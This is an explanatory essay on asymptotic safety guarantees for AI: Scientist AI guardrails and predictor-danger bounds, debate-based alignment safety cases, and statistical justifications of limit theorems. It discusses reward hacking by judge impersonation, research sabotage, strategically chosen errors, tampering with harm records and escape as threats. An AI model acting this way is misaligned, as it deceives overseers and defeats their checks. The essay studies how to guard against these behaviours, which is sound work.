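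A reader asked whether the agent only repeats what it has seen its human advisor do, in which case all the safety would come from the human. Kosoy replied that the agent generalises. It can take an action once it is confident that the advisor might take it, and the bound grows with the number of hypotheses, not with the number of situations. Her result assumed a world with finitely many states, and she considered extending it to more general worlds an open problem. Another reader suggested not requiring certainty and instead proving that the agent is nearly optimal by a given time with a given probability.

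The 2024 paper uses this last approach for data that need not be independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, because 1/posterior for the true theory never rises in expectation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. The price has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise a trader could buy the stock, sell it if it rose that much, and make money on average.

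The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and shortlists each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every moment. When it is on the shortlist, the highest harm probability that any shortlisted theory assigns is an upper bound on the true risk. This guarantee holds for finite samples and does not depend on an unknown N.

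But α depends on the prior probability of the true theory. Suppose the shortest description of that theory takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. Its prior is then about 10^−301, and a 1% chance of failure requires an α of about 10^−303. A theory would stay on the guardrail's shortlist until the evidence counted against it by roughly 700 nats. A shortlist that long would probably include some theory under which almost any useful action is harmful.

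An experiment in the same paper shows the trade-off on a small scale. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten slot machines with known features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward. If any reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee at the 95% level requires an α below 0.00005.

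Across 10,000 games, guardrails with α close to 0 blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, they blocked very little, and the agent died often. Values in between gave results similar to averaging over the posterior. At larger values of α, the estimated risk was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but these overestimates came from the less dangerous actions, where they mattered least. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the same guardrails usually underestimated the risk.

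### Realisability as a safety assumption

Both theorems assume realisability, meaning that the true theory is on the list. A misspecified language model has some excess loss but may still be useful, whereas misspecification can invalidate a bound on harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 forum post, argues that nobody can check the assumption independently. Checking it would require showing that one of the system's theories models the world well enough to predict harm correctly, which is the assurance the bound was meant to provide.

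The post also claims, a little too strongly, that there is no approximately correct fallback if the assumption fails. The 2024 paper points out that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a theory that predicts observations well may still predict harm badly. Suppose the true risk of an action is 50% and the true theory is missing from the list. Theory A puts the risk at 0.1%. Theory B puts it at 50% and starts with the same prior, but predicts ordinary observations slightly worse, by 0.01 nats each. After about 620 observations, A has the larger product of posterior and predicted risk, so the guardrail's estimate drops from 50% to 0.1% and it lets the action through. More data only increases its confidence in A, which is consistent with the theorem about misspecified lists.

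One reply is to make the list of theories so broad that it can hardly leave out the true one. In their later work, Bengio and his co-authors allow any theory that can be written as a computer program, however long, which covers every known scientific model. The true theory then plausibly has a positive prior, though perhaps an extremely small one.

 

A longer true theory has a smaller prior. In the all-times bound, a smaller prior means a smaller α, a longer shortlist and a more cautious guardrail. In the theorem for independent data, it means a later N. Broadening the list of candidate theories therefore makes misspecification less likely but leads to more caution or a longer wait, and the 2024 paper names excessive caution as an open problem.

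Even a complete list may contain theories that fit the data equally well. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, another forum post, objects that a system can't work out what causes what from observation alone, without acting or making causal assumptions. A reader replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly.

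The all-times bound handles this problem better than the other theorem because it allows theories with identical predictions. Data never change the relative odds of two such theories, so a small enough α keeps both on the shortlist. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply this to tampering, where the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, a guardrail that keeps both theories could block the first attempt to falsify the records.

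### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

These bounds assume the posterior is available. In practice a neural network would have to approximate it, and training might produce a network that skews its answers to bring about some outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a design meant to prevent this and a theorem about how likely that design is to fail.

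In this design, software first labels most of the training text as a record of what someone said. For example, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the network must estimate its probability to explain why people say what they say. A user can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would write. The paper specifies what this labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

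Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must not reward or select a predictor based on what happens after its answers are deployed. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects never feed back into the same training run. If developers record them later, they can use them only as ordinary data for a new run.

Let Q be the predictor and P_n the posterior given a fixed dataset of n records. The training loss is zero only when Q equals P_n. With n fixed, more computing power brings Q closer to P_n, because the system can generate as many practice questions as its computing power allows. Adding records would instead change P_n. In the terms used for language models, extra computing power can reduce the approximation and optimisation errors, but it can't correct errors in P_n that come from having too few records.

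The paper's accuracy claims are asymptotic and assume that, as training continues, the share of users' questions on which Q differs from P_n by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. The paper proves from this convergence that Q is rarely confident in an answer unless P_n is too. A loss with a single best solution makes convergence possible but doesn't guarantee that gradient-based training will achieve it.

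### Safety in the limit

The paper also uses P_n to define danger. Designers choose a harmful event H, and a guardrail withholds any answer that, according to Q, would raise the log odds of H by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to P_n, deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe.

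This choice removes the usual gap between training and use, since the same distribution is both the training target and the standard for judging the predictor. It also limits what "safe" means. If nothing in the records hints that a new compound is toxic, P_n gives it a low risk, and recommending it doesn't make a predictor dangerous by this definition. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether P_n reflects the relevant hazards.

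Appendix A of the paper gives a short argument for safety in the limit. As Q approaches P_n, the guarded version of Q approaches the guarded version of P_n. If the guarded P_n raises the log odds of H by no more than A_safe, then in the limit the same holds for the guarded Q. The step from Q to its guarded version needs some care, because a tiny error can determine whether the guardrail releases an answer exactly on its threshold, and Q can converge on most questions while still having large errors on rare ones.

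The condition on P_n is also substantial, because a limit on each answer doesn't limit the combined effect of many answers. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers, each answer raises the log odds of H by 0.01, and the increases add up. The log odds then rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues treat the condition as an extra assumption that developers must check for each deployment. They suggest setting a risk budget for the whole deployment and dividing it among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

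### A bound at every training step

No training run reaches the limit, and a predictor could be dangerous during training. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that the predictor at step t is dangerous. It treats training as random because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run.

The proof sorts predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, before training starts. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises the share within a band, at any step. The paper calls these R_shell and C_bad. Writing P_t for probabilities at step t,

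P_t(dangerous) = sum over bands of P_t(band) × P_t(dangerous | band)

≤ sum over bands of P_t(band) × C × P_0(dangerous | band)

≤ C × R × sum over bands of P_t(band) = C × R

The second line uses the definition of C and the third uses the definition of R. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so they drop out.

Suppose that at some step 70% of runs are in a band where one predictor in a million was dangerous at initialisation, and 30% are in a band where three in a million were. If these are the only bands and C is 10, the bound is 10 × 3, or 30 in a million. Weighting each band by its share of runs would give 16 in a million.

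The bound applies to each step separately. If a developer saves 1,000 versions during a run, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous could be up to 1,000 times the bound for a single step.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows by algebra once the requirement on C is granted. Formally, C only has to be finite, and that alone guarantees nothing. For example, if one in a billion predictors in a band was dangerous at initialisation, a training process that always ends in a dangerous predictor can satisfy the requirement with C equal to a billion. The bound on the probability of danger is then 1. The theorem is informative only if C is much smaller than 1/R.

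LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the central result as an argument that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. That description is fair if the conditions include a small product of R and C. The theorem doesn't establish that the product is small, and the case for it is informal.

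### Where 10^−20000 comes from

The argument that R is small begins with the number of coordinated errors that severe harm would require. Bengio had already argued in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 harmful turns of conversation with each of them, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

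The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all 10,000 answers, so a predictor that misjudges one manipulative remark is likely to misjudge similar ones. The table keeps the error rate at 1% and changes only how many errors are independent.

| What has to go wrong independently | Number of errors | Share of predictors |
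|---|---|---|
| Every turn with every user | 10,000 | 10^−20000 |
| Every turn, but with the same errors for all users | 100 | 10^−200 |
| Five general kinds of turn | 5 | 10^−10 |
| One shared blind spot for gradual manipulation | 1 | 10^−2 |

Even a rare shared flaw would dominate the calculation. If one predictor in a billion had a blind spot that caused all 10,000 errors, R would be at least 10^−9, no matter how unlikely it was to make the errors separately.

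Bengio and colleagues state that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because they define R as the actual share of dangerous predictors. This definition leaves the size of R unknown.

They also reply that a broad flaw would affect many other predictions, raise the loss and put the predictor in a different band. This doesn't help in the main theorem, because R is the largest share in any band, including those with high loss. It does help in Appendix B's refined version, which weights each band by how often training visits it. If training rarely ends in high-loss bands, a flaw that raises the loss a lot matters less.

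A low average loss permits more error on safety questions when they appear less often in training. The paper requires these questions to have some minimum weight in the loss. Suppose the weight is 1%, the loss is KL divergence, and the average loss is 0.0001 nats. The average over safety questions can then be as high as 0.01 nats. Reporting a risk of 1% when P_n gives 10% produces a loss of about 0.14 nats, so the predictor could make that mistake on roughly 7% of safety questions. R is supposed to measure whether those mistakes would combine to allow a catastrophe.

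### Geometry in place of independence

Appendix B uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each possible question. Predictors with similar loss have error vectors of similar length, and harm requires an unusually large part of the vector to lie along the few coordinates that matter for H.

Suppose there are a million coordinates, 10,000 of which matter, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of its squared length lies along the coordinates that matter. If a predictor is dangerous only when 2% does, the paper's formula puts the fraction of dangerous predictors below about 10^−850. The fraction is this small because, in a million dimensions, a random arrow almost always has close to 1% of its squared length along those coordinates.

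But real networks don't make errors equally in all directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss is nearly flat, since many predictors differ in those directions. In the example, if flat directions raised the average from 1% to 2%, about half of the predictors in the band would be dangerous instead of one in 10^850. In measurements on Pythia-1B, the loss was nearly flat in a great many directions. Nobody knows whether the errors that matter for safety lie along them, and Scientist AI would have a different training objective, but we shouldn't assume that harmful errors avoid flat directions.

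The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training often finds networks that are extremely rare at initialisation, such as ones that predict English well, because the loss rewards good predictions. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in their training process rewards danger, so only an accidental correlation could raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band. For example, dangerous predictors might happen to have smaller gradients, or to lie in regions where the optimiser tends to settle.

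This is a good reason to expect a smaller C than in training that rewards outcomes, but it gives no number. The network could also still develop an internal goal-directed process that no reward encouraged. The paper argues that such a process would either show up in the system's written explanations or have to produce the coordinated errors that the theorem covers. The paper concedes that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that it only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

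### Looking for a counterexample

According to the paper, neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice, but it suggests a way to disprove a claimed value of R. Researchers would sample predictors from many random initialisations and training runs, sort them by loss, and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training usually ends up. If they found many, the claim that R is small would be false. For C, they could test whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimiser predict which predictors in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

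A failed search would prove much less. If 3,000 independent draws from a band contain no dangerous predictor, the share of dangerous predictors is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound is far above 10^−850. Independent draws are also hard to get, because R concerns predictors at initialisation, and random networks almost never have a low loss. The paper suggests Langevin sampling, but a version of this noise-based method gave unreliable estimates of the learning coefficient in Pythia-1B.

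Researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous predictor, and the definition depends on P_n, which is intractable for any realistic dataset. They could calculate P_n exactly in an artificial world as small as the one with the exploding slot machines. Finding many dangerous predictors there would be a warning, but finding none would provide little evidence about a large system, because the argument relies on there being millions of questions and such a small world has too few to test it.

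## Training by debate: asymptotic guarantees in a safety case

Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because nothing in its training rewards it for influencing the world. Most developers train their systems with rewards, and researchers have looked for asymptotic guarantees for those systems too. One detailed proposal relies on debate, in which two AI models argue about a question, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner.

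Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first model traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the whole program. The 2018 paper proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle much harder questions than it could answer alone, but the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

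### Between testing and verification

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made asymptotic guarantees a focus of its alignment team's research agenda in May 2025. Proofs of these guarantees assume sufficient resources, which can include training time, network capacity and the quality of human data. The institute argues that experiments on current models may be too weak to show that future systems are safe, while full formal verification may be too hard.

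Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the institute's plans, describes three approaches. The first is testing, but test sets can't cover every case in advance. The second is verification, which would mean proving, for example, that a particular model never writes code with a backdoor, whatever its input. The third is a middle way: prove that any model that has converged has some safety property, then collect evidence that the actual model has converged. This avoids proving anything about the internals of a particular network, but it relies on the evidence of convergence to show that the theorem applies to that network.

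The institute wants to use these proofs in safety cases. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

### Four claims

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. To argue that this is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

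1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither model could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

Mathematics can establish only part of this. To support the claim about equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues compare debate to an ideal process in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. That process is impractical, so they need a theorem showing that debate gives nearly the same answers. Whether those answers are true depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over training, but if people are consistently wrong about something, a perfectly trained debater will learn to exploit that error.

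### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In debates that break a question into parts, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can locate the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but neither debater can find its factors. Alice divides the range where the smallest factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob has a one in ten chance of picking it, and Alice can then divide the interval he picks into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is 1 in 100,000.

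In prover-estimator debate, Bob (the estimator) gives a probability that each part of the argument is true, but doesn't have to find the error. Alice (the prover) picks one part and states whether his probability is too high or too low. If the debate ends there, a human judges whether that part is true. If Alice was right, she wins the difference between Bob's probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. If she was wrong, she loses that amount.

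In the example, Bob can give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks an interval at random and calls 90% too low, her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can gain only if she can tell where Bob's probabilities are wrong. In longer debates, she also gains when she correctly predicts an inconsistency between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

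This makes debate harder for an honest Alice. If a conclusion depends on all ten parts being true, a dishonest Bob can deny it by doubting each part by only 10 percentage points, which leaves Alice little to win. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong.

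Suppose a conclusion holds if a majority of published studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, one error is enough and ρ is 50. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, which makes them unstable in this sense. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

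### What the theorem requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in a debate with d levels of subclaims, Alice's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε if both players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of equilibrium. In this type of equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

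For example, with these constants, an error rate of 0.1% requires ε = 0.0002. If ρ = 4 and d = 5, the players must be within about 5 × 10^−8 of equilibrium, in a game where a single debate can be worth about 1. Stability must hold on all but about one question in 20 million, and so must the condition that an honest Alice can answer every part of her argument. The proof also gives Bob more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, which contributes 4 × 10^14 here. This is an upper limit, and a real Bob might need much less.

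The theorem describes the equilibrium rather than the path to it, so it doesn't specify how many training steps are needed. Its proof constructs Bob with a procedure nobody could run, since each step needs the correct answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol with better properties. Bob can either win the debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a part to dispute at random, with calculated probabilities. If Alice claims that two-thirds of studies support a conclusion that most don't support, at least a quarter of the studies she counts in favour don't belong there, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them.

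With five levels like this, he catches a lie at least once in 1,024 debates on average, and 4,700 debates give him a 99% chance of catching one. If there were 99 studies at each level, checking everything would mean examining about 10 billion claims. Honesty is the best strategy for both players on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The number of debates needed still grows exponentially with depth, and at 20 levels it would be about 10^12.

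### Evidence of convergence

There is no proof that training reaches equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem reasonable. This could show that small changes no longer help, but the theorem needs an equilibrium in which no available strategy would do much better. As evidence that training can reach one, they cite algorithms that efficiently solve games small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak because debate between neural networks is not such a game. A model may also fail to explore strategies that training would reward, so its rewards can level off before it reaches equilibrium. One proposed test is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward falls significantly, training had not reached equilibrium when the rewards leveled off.

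Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether training succeeded by Alice's average payoff, which should fall below a known threshold if training fails. In the example with five levels, honest play earns her at least 1/4,096. A drop in accuracy from 100% to 99.9% lowers the relevant limit on her payoff by only 2.4 × 10^−7. If payoffs vary by around 0.5 between debates, measuring that difference takes trillions of debates. The test also needs a strong Bob, because a weak one would let Alice earn a high payoff with wrong answers.

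The best experimental evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or the critic.

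With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct final answer | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled by playing versions of each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Improvement largely stopped about 40% of the way through training, and they saw no clear cycling between strategies. This is evidence that the debaters had stopped improving, but better strategies could still have existed. Accuracy levelled off below what training on correct answers achieved, so the model could have learned more mathematics than it did through debate.

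The result also depended on restricting the game. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made the explanations less detailed. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits.

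### How good are the judges?

Other experiments measure how much a debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a standard measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points. In the other two it made no significant difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this pattern is suggestive at best.

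Debate also helped human judges, but from a low starting point. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Guessing would give 50%, so these judges were far less reliable than the safety case requires. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that decline was not statistically significant.

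Even occasional mistakes by the judge can cause disproportionately many mistakes by the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. It constructs problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is reliable, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 20 and k = 100, that is on the order of 2,000 mistakes. The error rate in debate may therefore never approach the rate of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, it does approach the rate of wrong labels.

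Lechner and colleagues also found problems that cooperating debaters can learn with a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters can't learn at all. Opposing debaters can therefore fail to learn a winning honest strategy even when one exists.

### Keeping errors low in use

A model may behave differently once it meets new kinds of work, so Buhl and colleagues propose to keep debating its answers and retraining it during use. They support this with a regret bound on the system's total loss compared with an aligned one. If c is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between updates and T is the total number of decisions, the loss is at most proportional to

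c × k × √T

The average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But if we ignore the unknown constant and set k = 100, the total loss over a million decisions could still equal the loss from 100,000 of the worst possible ones. The bound is reassuring only if c is tiny, which is what Buhl and colleagues mean by a low-stakes setting.

The bound also assumes a perfect training signal. If debate leaves an error rate of ε′, the bound gains a term of c × ε′ × T, which stays a constant share of the decisions. More retraining can correct for a change in the questions but not for mistakes that the judge rewards.

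### Random errors and chosen errors

At an error rate of 0.1%, a system that gives a million answers makes 1,000 mistakes. If sabotaging a research project requires ten particular answers to be wrong, the chance of this happening through random, independent errors is 0.001^10, or 10^−30. A capable system that could choose where to make its mistakes would need only ten of its 1,000 to sabotage the project. Both systems have the same error rate, so a theorem that bounds only the rate doesn't distinguish between them. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls them strategically.

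Buhl and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that the agent can't make enough errors in one run to sabotage the research. In a run of 5,000 answers, for example, the expected number of errors is five, which would be too few if sabotage required 20.

But an average over many runs doesn't limit the errors in any one of them. A million answers make up 200 such runs, and all 1,000 mistakes could fall in a single run, where they would make a fifth of the answers wrong. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if runs can coordinate. Mistakes could also cluster without coordination if the system errs only on a certain kind of project. Buhl and colleagues also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. This helps against random misses, but not much against a flaw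 that the judge reliably overlooks.

### An incomplete case

Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers' work on safety cases concentrates on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record the risks that remain. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

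This criticism applies less to the debate proposal than to safety cases based mainly on testing, because the proposal's central evidence concerns how developers train the system, and training continues while the system is in use. But the proposal starts from a model that has already been pretrained. It also examines only one of its three threats in detail, sabotage through research papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre for later.

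Buhl and colleagues conclude that the safety argument based on debate is not strong with current techniques, and UK AISI said in 2025 that it was "currently far from being able to develop safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees".

Some of the institute's researchers later co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that continues this work with a grant of up to $160 million. Resolution notes that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that safe equilibria are useless if practical training can't reach them. It aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never strictly hold.

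## How limit results are justified

Resolution's plan relies on the idea that a proof about an idealised process can support claims about a real one that never reaches the ideal. Statisticians and philosophers were arguing about this long before anyone trained a language model. Sceptics think a limit theorem implies nothing about any actual dataset. Defenders have given several reasons to care about limits anyway, which support different uses.

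### Limit theorems and the sample at hand

Lucien Le Cam, who did much to build modern asymptotic statistics, wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". He thought they could at most suggest methods, which statisticians must then check on the case at hand. He would have preferred approximations with error bounds, but the bounds he could prove were often too crude to be useful, so he let n go to infinity.

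Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes this passage and points out that in many problems n can't grow. Minnesota, for example, has a fixed number of school districts, so the number can't go to infinity.

In his standard textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998), Aad van der Vaart also warns that most available limit results are, strictly speaking, logically useless because they come without an error bound. He still thinks they work well as approximations, and his introduction uses the t-test as an example. To test whether a mean has a certain value, a statistician divides the sample mean's distance from that value by its estimated standard error, and rejects the value if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the limit, this test rejects a true value 5% of the time for any distribution with finite variance. With normally distributed data, it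 does so 12% of the time for five observations, 6.5% for 20 and 5.3% for 100. We can't learn from the limit theorem alone that the approximation is poor at five observations and good at 100.

Geyer proposes justifying the usual formulas for maximum likelihood without reference to a sample size n. He argues that they are accurate if the log-likelihood of the actual data is close to a quadratic function of the parameters with nearly constant curvature. He tried this on a genetic model in which every individual can be related to every other, so there are no independent observations to count. The usual formulas were slightly biased with 500 individuals but needed no correction with 2,000.

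Geyer found this out with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many datasets from the fitted model and applies the method to each. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since the only general justification for the bootstrap is itself asymptotic. But for any particular parameter value, a long enough simulation gives the method's error to any desired precision, so the remaining uncertainty is about which value is the true one.

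Experiments on artificial corpora also help justify limit results for language models. Xie and colleagues knew the exact process that generated their training text, so they could check how a real network behaved when the theorem's assumptions held. Nobody has an exact description of the process that produces web text, so how well their findings carry over to models trained on it depends on how closely the two processes resemble each other.

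### Consistency as a minimum requirement

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, gave a well-known defence of limits in trying to justify learning from experience. Nobody can prove that a coin's future tosses will resemble its past ones. But if the frequency of heads does approach some limit, someone who always estimates that limit by the frequency so far will eventually get within any chosen margin of it and stay there. If there is no limit, no method could have found it, so they lose nothing by trying.

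But infinitely many other rules also pass this test. For example, a rule could add 1,000/n to the observed frequency after n tosses and cap the result at 1. This rule has the same limit, but after 100 tosses with 50 heads, its estimate of the probability of heads is 1. Like the estimator that outputs 17 until it has 10^100 observations, it shows that convergence alone doesn't restrict the estimate from any finite number of observations.

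Researchers in formal learning theory, which grew out of Gold's work on identifying languages, try to fix this by adding requirements about how a learner reaches the limit. The philosophers Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte have argued that a learner should converge to the truth and also change its mind as few times as possible. Schulte applies this to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or the first k that people examine are green and the rest are blue, for some unknown k. A learner who guesses "all green" until a blue emerald turns up changes its mind at most once. A learner who starts by guessing that all emeralds after the 100th are blue must give up that guess if the 101st is green. It must eventually switch to "all green", in case that is true, and a later blue emerald would force a second change. Requiring as few changes as possible therefore favours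 guessing "all green" from the start.

A guarantee in the limit sets no deadline for a method's last change of answer. Kelly attributes this to the problem itself, since no method could rule out a blue emerald turning up later. A guarantee in the limit is then the best available, and a method without one is worse than it needs to be.

This defence supports impossibility results better than it supports guarantees. If no method can converge on the truth even with unlimited data, then no method can have a finite-sample error bound that shrinks to zero across the same range of possible truths. Gold's theorem rules out many guarantees in this way. A proof that some method converges, however, does not limit how large its error can be at any given sample size.

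Requiring consistency can also lead to worse estimates. Suppose we want the mean of a quantity with a variance of 1, and a theoretical calculation gives an answer that is always off by 0.01, in an unknown direction. The calculation is inconsistent because more data doesn't improve it, but its squared error is only 0.0001. The sample mean is consistent and has an expected squared error of 1/n, so it does better only with more than 10,000 observations. With 1,000 observations, choosing the sample mean because it is consistent makes the expected squared error ten times larger.

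A defender of consistency can reply that we don't have to choose between the two estimates. A weighted average of them, with the weight on the sample mean rising towards 1 as n grows, is consistent and does better than either at every n.

| Observations | Fixed bias of 0.01 | Sample mean | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

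The table gives expected squared errors in millionths. The best weights depend on the size of the bias, which people rarely know in practice. The better argument for consistency is therefore that it protects against a bias of unknown size. This protection matters little to someone who has 1,000 observations and good reason to think the bias is small.

Comparing methods by their limits can also hide an advantage that exists at every sample size n. The James–Stein estimator estimates three or more means at once by pulling the sample means towards zero. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bootstrap asymptotics*, it has a lower expected squared error than the sample means at every n, whatever the true values are. In the limit, the advantage remains only if all the true means are zero. For ten true means whose squares add up to 1, with unit variance for each observation, the standard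 formula gives an error reduction of about 38% at n = 10 but only 0.6% at n = 1,000.

### Limits as shorthand for rates

Many statisticians would say that they were never interested in infinity itself. They state a limit because it is simple, and expect that someone could replace it with an approximation and a rate. Working directly with finite samples is often unattractive. According to a MathSciNet review of van der Vaart's book, nearly all notions of finite-sample optimality have proved too limiting to serve as a basis for statistical theory.

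Under suitable conditions, bounds that hold at a fixed sample size can replace limit theorems about maximum likelihood. *Parametric estimation. Finite sample theory* (2011) proves such bounds and derives the classical limit theorems from them. The bounds also cover the case in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data, which is closer to how developers train language models.

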